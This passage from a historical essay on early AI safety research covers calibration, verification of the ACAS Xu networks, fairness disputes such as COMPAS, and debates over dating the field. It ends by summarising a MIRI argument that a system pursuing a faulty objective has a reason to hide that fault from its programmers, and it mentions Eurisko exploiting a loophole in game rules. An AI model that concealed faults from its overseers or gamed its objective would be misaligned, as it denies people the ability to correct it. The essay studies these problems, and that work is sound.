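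Temperature scaling, the remedy they recommend, divides the scores by a temperature $T$, as in defensive distillation, but only after training. They choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out examples. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy does not change. In the example above, if there are only two categories, $T = 2$ turns 95% into about 81% and 60% into about 55%, and the calibration error falls from 10 points to 0.7.

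In Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced the error of the 110-layer network from 16.53 to 1.26 points, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48 to 1.86 points. Finding $T$ took a fraction of a second. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 adjustable numbers overfitted the held-out examples and raised the 110-layer network's error to 25.49 points. Temperature scaling became a standard method, and researchers are still studying its mathematical properties, as in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026).

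A low calibration error does not make a model useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the held-out examples and the data the model receives in use come from the same distribution, so a temperature that is right for familiar photographs may be wrong for unfamiliar ones. One practical reason for their work was that self-driving cars should rely on other sensors when the camera's network has low confidence.

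### Proving what a network will do

All these methods give estimates, but engineers who certify aircraft often want proof. Verifying a network means proving that its output satisfies some condition for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested. In practice, a program searches for a counterexample, an input in the range whose output breaks the condition. If the program shows that none exists, the condition holds.

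Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, verified a network by replacing it with a rougher model made of linear constraints. If the rough model is safe, the real network must be too. A counterexample in the rough model may not hold in the real network, in which case the program refines the model and tries again. Their networks had at most 20 hidden units. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) treats this work as the start of the field.

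Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified properties of larger networks, with 300 hidden units each. The Stanford group applied their method to an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had first stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and then trained 45 small networks to replace it in under three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advice: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing. The designers of an earlier version had tested it in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't rule out a bad answer in a situation that wasn't simulated.

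Verification is computationally hard because $\max(0, x)$ bends at zero. If the sign of a unit's input is known, the unit is just a linear equation, and standard software can solve millions of those. But each unit has two cases, so $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations. For 300 units that is about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems for which no known method is fast in every case.

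Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by putting off the choice. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the rule that the output equals $\max(0, x)$. It then repairs the violations one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only after five failed repairs. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units, many of which can then be only positive or only negative. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the case for all the rest.

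Katz and colleagues checked ten conditions. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks always advise some action in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. For another condition, about a distant and much slower aircraft, they got proofs for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing and 1.5 million splits, and ran out of time on the other four. In one case they found a counterexample, an input for which a network's advice differed from the table's. There were already signs of this fault in simulations, and the designers planned to retrain the network.

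They also proved that no adversarial examples existed near particular inputs, which a failed attack cannot show. For one test point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could change by at most 0.01, and about four hours when the limit was 0.1, because a larger range leaves more units that could be either active or inactive. Proving this for all inputs at once was feasible only for much smaller networks.

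The proofs have gaps. The software used rounded arithmetic, which in principle allows a false result, and a proof that a network gives certain advice does not show that following the advice prevents a collision. The task was also easier because the inputs were distances and speeds, so an engineer could write down the right answer. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so the conditions that can be checked for image classifiers are mostly ones such as "small changes do not alter the label". The networks were also small, with roughly 13,000 weights each compared with AlexNet's 60 million. Progress since then has been slow. Katz and colleagues' method covered only fully connected networks, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional ones, the type that won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

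## Fairness in machine learning, 2008 to 2017

Katz and colleagues could verify an aircraft system because its engineers knew what advice it should give. When a model helps decide who gets a loan or who waits for trial in jail, people disagree about what it should do. Researchers on fairness in machine learning tried to specify the right behaviour. They found that the usual objective, accurate prediction, leaves out things people care about, and that several reasonable ways of adding them conflict. Both findings matter for safety because anyone who trains a system has to give it an objective. Most of this research did not involve neural networks.

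### Individual fairness

*Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that deleting race, sex and similar attributes from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. For example, if most people in a postcode belong to one minority, a rule that refuses loans to everyone there works much like a rule that mentions race, as in the old practice of redlining. Pedreschi and colleagues proved a formal result connecting such apparently safe rules with discriminatory ones, and tested their approach on German credit records.

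Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a positive definition of fairness: similar people should get similar decisions. One of their examples came from a newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which a credit card company then used to choose the card it offered each visitor. Their condition, now usually called individual fairness, is

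$$D\big(M(x),\,M(y)\big) \le d(x,y).$$

$M(x)$ lists the probability of each outcome for person $x$, and $D$ is the distance between two such lists. The number $d(x,y)$ measures how different persons $x$ and $y$ are for the task. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can be the difference between their chances of a yes. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. This rules out a sharp cut-off, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of it would have chances of 100% and 0%. Within these limits the lender can pursue its own interests, and standard software can find the best permitted rule.

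Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that the hard part is choosing $d$, the measure of how similar two people are. They suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. This doesn't settle the moral disagreement about who counts as similar, but it makes the disagreement visible.

Machine learning researchers began to meet regularly on the subject in 2014. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, on 12 December of that year, at the large conference now called NeurIPS. The NeurIPS announcement cites a White House report on big data, which warned of "encoding discrimination in automated decisions". Its questions include what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be and how to design classifiers that people can interpret.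 One participant, who had left a job in 2011 to study these questions, was "super excited that this workshop happened at all" (mathbabe, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, 2014). The series had reached its fifth workshop by July 2018, according to FAT/ML (2018).

### Fairness between groups

Most later definitions compare groups instead of individuals. Let $A$ be the group a person belongs to, $Y$ the true outcome (1 if the person would repay a loan, for example) and $\hat Y$ the model's decision. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in both groups:

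$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=0) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=1).$$

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) repeats two objections to demographic parity that Dwork and colleagues had raised. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it lent to the same percentage of each. This could easily happen by accident if the lender had little data on the second group. Demographic parity can also forbid a perfect model. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a lender that lent to exactly the people who would repay would violate it.

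Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds instead, which requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=0,\, Y=y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A=1,\, Y=y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}.$$

Under equalized odds, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one in both groups, and the same holds among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires this only for those who would repay. A perfect model satisfies both. An imperfect one can often be adjusted after training by using a different cut-off for each group, and sometimes a random choice between two cut-offs. Hardt and colleagues liked that a lender whose model is poor for one group bears more of the cost, and so has a reason to collect better data.

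Calibration within groups means that the model is calibrated, as defined in the previous section, for each group separately. In both groups, 30% of the people to whom the model gives a 30% risk should turn out to be positive cases.

Demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration depend only on the decision or score, the outcome and the group. Hardt and colleagues proved that no criterion of this kind can distinguish some situations that people might judge differently, because different causes can produce the same statistics.

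### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of scores and matched them with later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a person as reoffending if a new offence within two years led to a jail booking, and treats scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". The counts it published, for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants, give these percentages:

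| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

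ProPublica called the program biased because of the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, pointed to the last row. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports Northpointe's argument that a test cannot be biased if it is right equally often for all groups. ProPublica answered that things look very different to the people the program wrongly classified as future criminals.

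Both sides' figures were correct. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been labeled high risk, while Northpointe measured how many of the people labeled high risk went on to reoffend.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a data-processing error that neither side had noticed at the time, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the last row of the table but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. A more basic limitation is that the records show arrests, not crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the difference between 51% and 39% partly reflects that.

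### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how the quantities in the table constrain each other. Take a group of $N$ people of whom a share $p$, the base rate, will reoffend. The number of reoffenders whom the program labels higher risk is

$$TP = pN(1-\mathrm{FNR}),$$

where FNR is the false negative rate. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of correct labels among all higher-risk labels, $TP/(TP+FP)$, so the number of false positives is

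$$FP = TP\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} .$$

Dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3. With a base rate of 0.5, the program correctly labels 350 of the 500 reoffenders as likely to reoffend. Those 350 are 60% of everyone it labels, so it also wrongly labels about 233 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of about 0.47. With a base rate of 0.3, it labels 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 140 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of 0.20.

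The identity shows that some imbalance in the COMPAS error rates was unavoidable, but the rates could still have been different. In the Broward County data, the difference in base rates alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants, and the actual ratio is 1.9. The rest comes from the lower false negative rate for black defendants, which their slightly higher PPV partly offsets. Equal false positive rates were possible at the same PPVs, but the program would then have missed about 62% of black reoffenders instead of 28%.

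Another option is to give up equal predictive value. ProPublica reported that Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores to make the error rates the same for both groups. The predictive value, meaning the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who reoffended, stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the label no longer meant the same thing for both groups.

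Chouldechova's paper treats equal PPV as a consequence of calibration, which is not quite right. She found that Black and white defendants with the same COMPAS score reoffended at similar rates. But the higher-risk label covers scores from 5 to 10, so a group with a larger share of 9s and 10s under that label will have a higher PPV, even if each score corresponds to the same reoffense rate in both groups. This may partly explain the gap between the PPVs of 63% and 59%.

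*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) avoided the problem by working with the scores directly. It considered calibration within groups together with two balance conditions, which extend equalized odds to scores. Positive cases must have the same average score in both groups, and so must negative cases. The paper proved that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

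The reasoning is short. Let $p_t$ be the base rate in group $t$, $y$ the average score of positive cases and $x$ the average score of negative cases. Under the balance conditions, $x$ and $y$ are the same for both groups. Under calibration, the average score in each group equals its base rate:

$$p_t\,y + (1-p_t)\,x = p_t, \qquad\text{or}\qquad x = \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\,(1-y).$$

If the base rates differ, the fraction on the right has a different value for each group, but $x$ is the same for both. The equation can then hold for both groups only if both sides are zero, which means that every negative case scores 0 and every positive case scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears, and giving everyone the same score meets all three conditions, although it is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can hold approximately only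 if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

There is a good argument for each condition. If scores are not calibrated within groups, a judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. If the balance conditions fail, people in one group who will never reoffend get undeservedly higher scores than similar people in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend a choice. Chouldechova thought it should depend on what the score is for. When a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty, people who would not reoffend are punished more on average if their group has a higher false positive rate. If the label added a year in jail, for example, black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than white ones. When the label brings extra help instead, the argument for equal error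 rates is different. She also warned against abandoning risk scores because of bad headlines, since human judgement tends to be less accurate and may be biased too.

### Finding and removing a gender direction

COMPAS did not use deep learning. Northpointe kept its exact calculation secret, but ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reports that the formula used factors such as education and employment. The company had also published a study of the scores in 2009, three years before AlexNet. Kleinberg and colleagues did not study neural networks, but their theorem covers any method of scoring people, including a deep network or a human judge.

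Research on word embeddings was closer to deep learning, because language-processing networks often used embeddings as inputs. An embedding gives every word a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear around it in a large body of text. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied an embedding produced from Google News articles by word2vec, a method whose own network is too shallow to count as deep. The difference between two words' lists often corresponds to a relationship between the words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

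Such analogies can mislead because the usual procedure does not allow the original word as an answer. A program completing "he is to doctor as she is to ..." cannot answer "doctor", and may answer "nurse" only for that reason. Bolukbasi and colleagues also had better evidence. They placed occupations on a line from "she" to "he" and asked American crowd workers how stereotyped each occupation was. The positions and the ratings had a correlation of 0.51.

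To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues first had to locate gender in the embedding:

1. Take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtract one word's list from the other's.
2. Find the single direction $g$ that accounts for most of the variation in these ten differences. One direction stood out clearly, much more than it would have for random lists.
3. Separate words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother", from the rest. The researchers chose 218 gendered words using dictionary definitions and trained a classifier to find others, which gave 6,449 in a vocabulary of 3 million.
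4. Remove the gender component from every remaining word $w$ and rescale the result to length 1:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{w - (w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w - (w\cdot g)\,g\|}.$$

5. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along $g$. A neutral word like "babysit" is then equally close to both.

The researchers generated 150 "she" and "he" analogies before and after this treatment. The share that a majority of crowd workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed. The fifth step can remove useful distinctions between paired words, because "to grandfather a regulation" is an English expression and "to grandmother a regulation" isn't.

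It is less clear how much bias remained outside $g$. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football" in the original embedding, and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of its similarity to "softball" to gender. The treatment moved "receptionist" down the list, but they had no independent measure of how much indirect bias there should be. Words that share a stereotype can stay close together after one direction is removed. Still, the work showed that researchers could find a human concept as a direction in a learned space and delete it with simple algebra, an idea later applied to language models.

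Bolukbasi and colleagues rejected the objection that an embedding only reflects society, and that people should therefore change society instead. They replied that a search engine using the embedding could rank a computer science student called John above an otherwise identical one called Mary, which would widen the existing gender gap. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured similar associations for race as well as gender. They concluded that "text corpora contain recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", as quoted in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* (2019).

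### Deep networks that hide or amplify group differences

Other researchers tried to remove group membership from the data before giving it to a classifier. Hardt and colleagues describe a 2013 proposal by Zemel and others to convert each person's record into a new list of numbers that keeps as much information as possible but doesn't reveal whether the person belongs to the protected group. Any classifier that uses only these lists automatically satisfies demographic parity and shares that criterion's weaknesses. In 2015 Louizos and others extended the idea with deep autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. This was fairness research on deep networks, but it came about two years after the first papers on interpretability and adversarial examples, so it does not shorten the production delay.

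In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that a model can be more biased than its training data. They used a deep convolutional network to extract features from photographs, and a second model to predict from those features the activity and who was doing it. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training photographs but only 16% in the model's predictions for new photographs. Across 212 activities, the majority gender's share rose by 5 percentage points on average, and by 7 for activities that were already strongly skewed.

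Training a model for accuracy can be enough to produce this effect. Suppose a model cannot tell the cook's gender in 100 photographs, of which 67 show women. If it answers "woman" every time, it gets 67 right. If it preserves the proportions by answering "woman" at random 67% of the time, it gets only about 56 right. A model scored only on correct answers therefore does better by exaggerating the pattern. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, make the general point that optimising predictive accuracy does not ensure good outcomes when people use the predictions to make decisions. They trace a similar concern in AI safety, which distinguishes between intended and specified rewards, though they describe the two fields as siloed.

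Zhao and colleagues' remedy adjusts the model's predictions for the whole test set together, without retraining the model. For each activity, it requires the predicted share of men to be within 5 percentage points of their share in the training data. An algorithm repeatedly changes the scores of predictions that violate this requirement until all the shares are in range or it reaches 100 rounds. This reduced the average amplification by 40.5% for activities and by 47.5% in a second task about objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. For cooking, the predicted share of men rose only from 16% to 20%. Removing all the amplification would have raised it only to about 33%, the share in a collection of photographs from the web, and the method cannot determine whether that is the right target.

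## The view that safety research on deep learning began early

People who say that safety research on deep learning began early count any work that helps make networks safe, whatever the researchers' reasons for doing it. Similarly, a metallurgist who finds out why aluminium cracks makes aircraft safer, even without ever thinking about aircraft. In 2013, researchers were finding out why a network misreads a slightly altered photograph and what its units respond to, which anyone who wants a network to be safe needs to know.

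It is also awkward to date a field by its researchers' motives. Two groups arrived at nearly the same attack in 2013, but only Biggio's was concerned with security. Counting only work with protective motives would include the Biggio group's attack on shallow PDF detectors but exclude the other group's attack on AlexNet.

*Unintentional AI safety research*, a post on LessWrong, takes this view furthest. It counts any research that contains information relevant to AI safety, whatever its purpose, and proposes searching the technical literature for it systematically. The cases it lists include adversarial examples, feature visualization, and Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that won the US championship of a role-playing game in 1981 and 1982 by exploiting a loophole in the rules.

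### A review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tried to find out what published safety research is about. In November 2023 they searched the academic databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with designing, deploying, operating or retiring a system. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*.

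They then read the papers and dropped those that were not mainly about AI, did not give a clear need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers in data, and others dealt with poor monitoring, unsafe exploration by learning agents, adversarial attacks and changing data. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers on agents that tamper with their own reward signal and on malevolent superintelligence. In an article about the review, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that very few of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested concrete remedies.

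The small share of papers about extinction is partly a result of the search method. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, so searching for it brings in many papers on mislabelled data. Databases of peer-reviewed papers also leave out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the AI risk community published much of its thinking, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Someone who searched only those forums would think a large share of safety research was about extinction.

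Reviewers looking for safety research recognised the outside work as an example of it, which supports the early view regardless of the share. The review's representative papers include Goodfellow and colleagues on adversarial examples, Madry's group on training against the worst case, Nguyen and colleagues on meaningless images, and Karpathy and colleagues on networks that read text. Karpathy's group had worried mainly that people who don't understand networks will struggle to design better ones, so the reviewers seem to have applied their test of motive generously. The review is weaker evidence for an early date, because it found that the number of papers grew only from 2016.

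### An argument for the broad definition

The review shows that one can define safety broadly. Two philosophers, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that one should. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many researchers would agree that AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. In practice they often use the term only for catastrophes that future systems might cause, or only for a branch of safety engineering.
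2. Since what people profess and what they do conflict, it makes sense to ask which concept would be best to have. A good one should explain what the central research programmes have in common, and it should help to reduce the harm AI does.
3. A definition based on catastrophe explains little. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on present systems, and work on adversarial robustness or interpretability has no special connection with catastrophe. A definition based on engineering leaves out theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm people.
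4. Both narrow definitions also do worse at reducing harm, because a community that rules out some harms or methods in advance will pass over useful projects and ignore people who know about them.
5. The broad definition is therefore the best one, and research on bias or privacy belongs to AI safety as much as research on loss of control does.

They support the third step with the example of language models, which produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. Someone who studies only the bomb-making instructions would miss the shared cause. The division they object to does exist. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp.

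They point out that two groups could run similar experiments on present networks, and only one might explain how the results bear on future, more capable systems. Under a definition based on catastrophe, only that group would be doing safety research, although both had learned the same thing. In practice, the people who add such an explanation are those already worried about catastrophe. A history of the years before 2018 that uses this definition will therefore find, by definition, that safety research began when the AI risk community took it up.

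Harding and Kirk-Giannini also consider the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They answer that research on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't. They assume that people can compare the merits of very different projects. This is hard when one of the harms has never happened, so a funder might reasonably set money aside for research on catastrophes. But this dispute is about how to organise research today and has little bearing on when the research began.

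The words "aimed at" are a bigger problem for the early date. Preventing harm was not the main purpose of the two papers that started research on adversarial examples in deep networks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, read literally, excludes both papers, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat the subject as central. Defenders of the early date could reply that a research programme can have an aim that its first contributors did not share, or they could replace "aimed at" with "relevant to", as the LessWrong post does. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against any looser definition because they think the projects it covered would have nothing in common. Defenders can use Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case against narrow definitions, but need their own argument for the looser definition that gives the earliest date.

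### The production delay under each counting rule

ImageNet published its 2012 results in October of that year. The first paper on adversarial examples in deep networks appeared in December 2013, so the production delay is 14 months. If *Concrete Problems*, which appeared in June 2016, was the first safety research on deep networks, the delay is 44 months.

The table shows the delay in months under several rules. It also gives two later starting dates: December 2013, when DeepMind reported that a deep network had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, and March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A minus sign means the research came before the event.

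| Counting rule | First work that clearly qualifies | From ImageNet, October 2012 | From Atari, December 2013 | From Go, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: how deep networks fail | First adversarial-example paper, December 2013 | 14 | 0 | −27 |
| Stated purpose: reducing any harm | Defensive distillation, November 2015 | 37 | 23 | −4 |
| Stated purpose: AI safety by name | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | 44 | 30 | 3 |
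| Affiliation: an author employed or funded by the AI risk community | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | 44 | 30 | 3 |

Defensive distillation is in the table because Papernot and his collaborators presented it as a protection against attackers. An earlier paper with a protective aim may exist, so 37 months is an upper limit. The 44 months in the last row is also an upper limit. *Concrete Problems* qualifies for that row through Paul Christiano's grant from the Future of Life Institute, which began making grants in 2015, and another grantee could have published something on deep networks a little sooner.

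A later starting date lowers every figure by the same amount, so the difference between counting by topic and counting by name stays at 30 months. The early view is about that difference. The starting date matters more for judging whether anybody was slow. Nobody was slow under any of these rules if the count starts at the Go match, but even the first adversarial-example paper came more than a year after ImageNet, though part of that time went into research and writing.

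Identifying safety research by affiliation would miss most of the field in 2026, although affiliation looks like the most objective of the rules. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count of papers at three leading machine learning conferences, found ties to safety organisations and their funders for 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and for 150 of 954 in 2026. It estimates that its search missed around 10% of ties, which is too few to change this conclusion.

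Histories built around organisations also tend to give late dates. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 323 events from 2005 to 2026, mostly foundings, grants and publications connected with the AI risk community, and dates the start of mechanistic interpretability to March 2020. That date is reasonable for the organised research programme, but by then researchers had been making pictures of what single units respond to for more than a decade.

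### Research that came before the breakthrough

Those early pictures are also a problem for the view that safety research on deep learning began early. Erhan and colleagues published their method of activation maximization in June 2009. If interpretability counts as safety research whatever its motive, the production delay is minus 40 months. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verification of a very small neural network would also make the delay negative.

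A delay measures how long people took to respond to an event, so work done three years before the event can't be a response to it. The negative figure does show that part of the method already existed when the ImageNet result arrived, so a newcomer in 2012 would not have had to start from nothing. But it can't show that researchers were quick to notice that a powerful new technology had safety problems.

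One solution is to move the starting date back to July 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators published a practical way of training deep networks. Erhan and colleagues studied networks trained with methods of this kind, and their 2009 paper appeared 35 months after that date. But in 2006 few people outside a small group of specialists had reason to think that deep learning would prevail over other approaches. Counting from 2006 also puts *Concrete Problems* at 119 months, which would be a harsh standard for people who were not specialists.

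It is better to keep October 2012 and count only research that the new networks prompted. One can judge this without guessing at motives, from which networks the researchers studied and whether anyone could have done the same work earlier. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus analysed the internals of AlexNet and fixed flaws they found. A month later, Szegedy and colleagues attacked AlexNet, and Simonyan and colleagues generated images from a network trained on ImageNet. Nobody could have written these papers in this form before 2012, and the appearance of all three within about a month suggests they were a response to the new networks. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, likewise connect Zeiler and Fergus's paper with the time when convolutional networks were beginning to take off.

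This rule excludes the work from 2009 and 2010, and the production delay is 13 months if interpretability counts and 14 if it doesn't. This seems the most defensible version of the early view, but it also excludes most of the research on spam filters, dataset bias and fairness, because researchers would have done that work even if AlexNet had never existed. The excluded work may still be safety research, but it can't be evidence of a quick response to deep learning. The early date therefore depends only on research into adversarial examples and interpretability.

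The ImageNet result may only partly have prompted the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, which shared an author and much of its method with the 2009 paper on activation maximization. Some version of the 2013 paper might well have been written without the ImageNet result, but it would probably have attracted much less attention, because the surprise was finding such errors in networks that were otherwise so good.

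### From first papers to a field

The first paper on a problem shows that somebody had noticed it, but not that many people were working on it. The figures on the volume of research give weaker support to the view that safety research on deep learning began early.

The bibliometric study *AI safety* (2020) covers publications from 1985 to 2019 and finds a marked increase from 2015, more than two years after the ImageNet result. It shows the yearly volumes for each topic only in charts, so it is better evidence for when the increase began than for how many papers existed in a given year, such as 2014. It also leaves out verification research, including Katz and colleagues' proofs about the aircraft system.

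Any study of this kind depends on its search terms, which favour research that already has a name. The title and abstract of Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper contain none of the words "safety", "robust" and "adversarial". A search for these words would miss this paper, which started the subject, but find later ones that used the established terms. Such searches therefore tend to date the start of a field too late. They can also return papers unrelated to safety, since "alignment" may refer to matching up two images and "bias" to a property of a statistical estimate.

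Toner and Acharya reduced this problem by using a map that groups papers into clusters based on the citations between them. They looked for clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a safety keyword, then read titles and abstracts to see what each cluster was about. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers in total. A paper could be in one of them without using any of the keywords.

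| Area | Papers in the clusters | Growth over time |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Almost none before 2014, slow growth from about 2015, rapid from about 2017 |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Rapid in the second half of the 2010s |
| Reward learning | 4,039 | Steadier, with more papers in the early 2010s |

Reward learning, in which a system learns from people what its objective should be, goes back the furthest. The three most cited works in its clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Toner and Acharya found it an awkward fit for AI safety, because much of the research was about making robots more responsive to their users. Here too, counting by topic includes work from well before deep learning.

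The robustness figures suggest a slower start than the figure of 14 months does. The beginning of 2015 was 27 months after October 2012, and the beginning of 2017 was 51 months after. However, the method probably makes the early years look emptier than they were. Toner and Acharya judged each candidate cluster by papers from the previous five years, which favours recent lines of research, and the older work on spam and malware may sit in clusters about computer security. They also left out "distributional shift" as a keyword because researchers use it in so many parts of machine learning. "Almost none before 2014" therefore describes research connected by citation to the later work on deep networks, which is close to the research that the early view is about.

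Under narrower definitions, safety research began much later. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counts only research on highly capable systems as safety and puts robustness and explanation of narrow models in a separate class. By this definition, ten conferences had 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Silva compares this result with Roytburg and Miller's broader count and concludes that the scope of safety is a matter of definition. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a similar definition and counts 9 safety papers among the 2,701 accepted in 2019. By that standard, the leading conferences had almost no safety research seven years after AlexNet, and *Concrete Problems* was early.

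A definition designed for the systems of the 2020s fits 2013 poorly, because no network was highly capable in this sense then and researchers could only study the networks that existed. But the number of papers does limit how strongly one can argue that safety research began early. There were only a handful of safety-relevant papers on deep networks in 2014, mostly about image classifiers, and hundreds by the end of 2017.

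## The view that this work addressed different problems

One can accept every date in the previous section and still think that the delay stands. The few safety-relevant papers of 2013 and 2014 were mostly about programs that label photographs, whereas the AI risk community worried about capable systems that pursue the wrong objective or mislead the people supervising them. If research on mislabelled photographs does not count as work on that problem, the first clear candidate for the start of such work is *Concrete Problems*, and the production delay stays at 44 months.

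### What the outside work took for granted

Most of the outside work assumed that somebody knows the right answer. Szegedy and colleagues could call "ostrich" a mistake because anyone can see what the picture shows. The formulas for the fast gradient sign method and Madry's training objective both require the correct label $y$, but nobody has a list of correct labels for what a powerful system ought to do.

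In July 2016, MIRI published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda in which Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example. Suppose the trainers want a system to put food in a room. They give it readings from a camera and a scale, and a person presses a button whenever there is food. A fake sandwich that fools the camera, the scale and the person fits this training data as well as a real one does. The system could have an accurate picture of the room and still produce the fake, because the data does not determine which of the two the trainers wanted.

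A classifier is also passive. It labels pictures and does not react to being examined. Taylor and colleagues were concerned with systems that can model their programmers. If such a system pursues a faulty objective, it will achieve less of that objective once its programmers find and repair the fault, so it has a reason to hide the fault from them.

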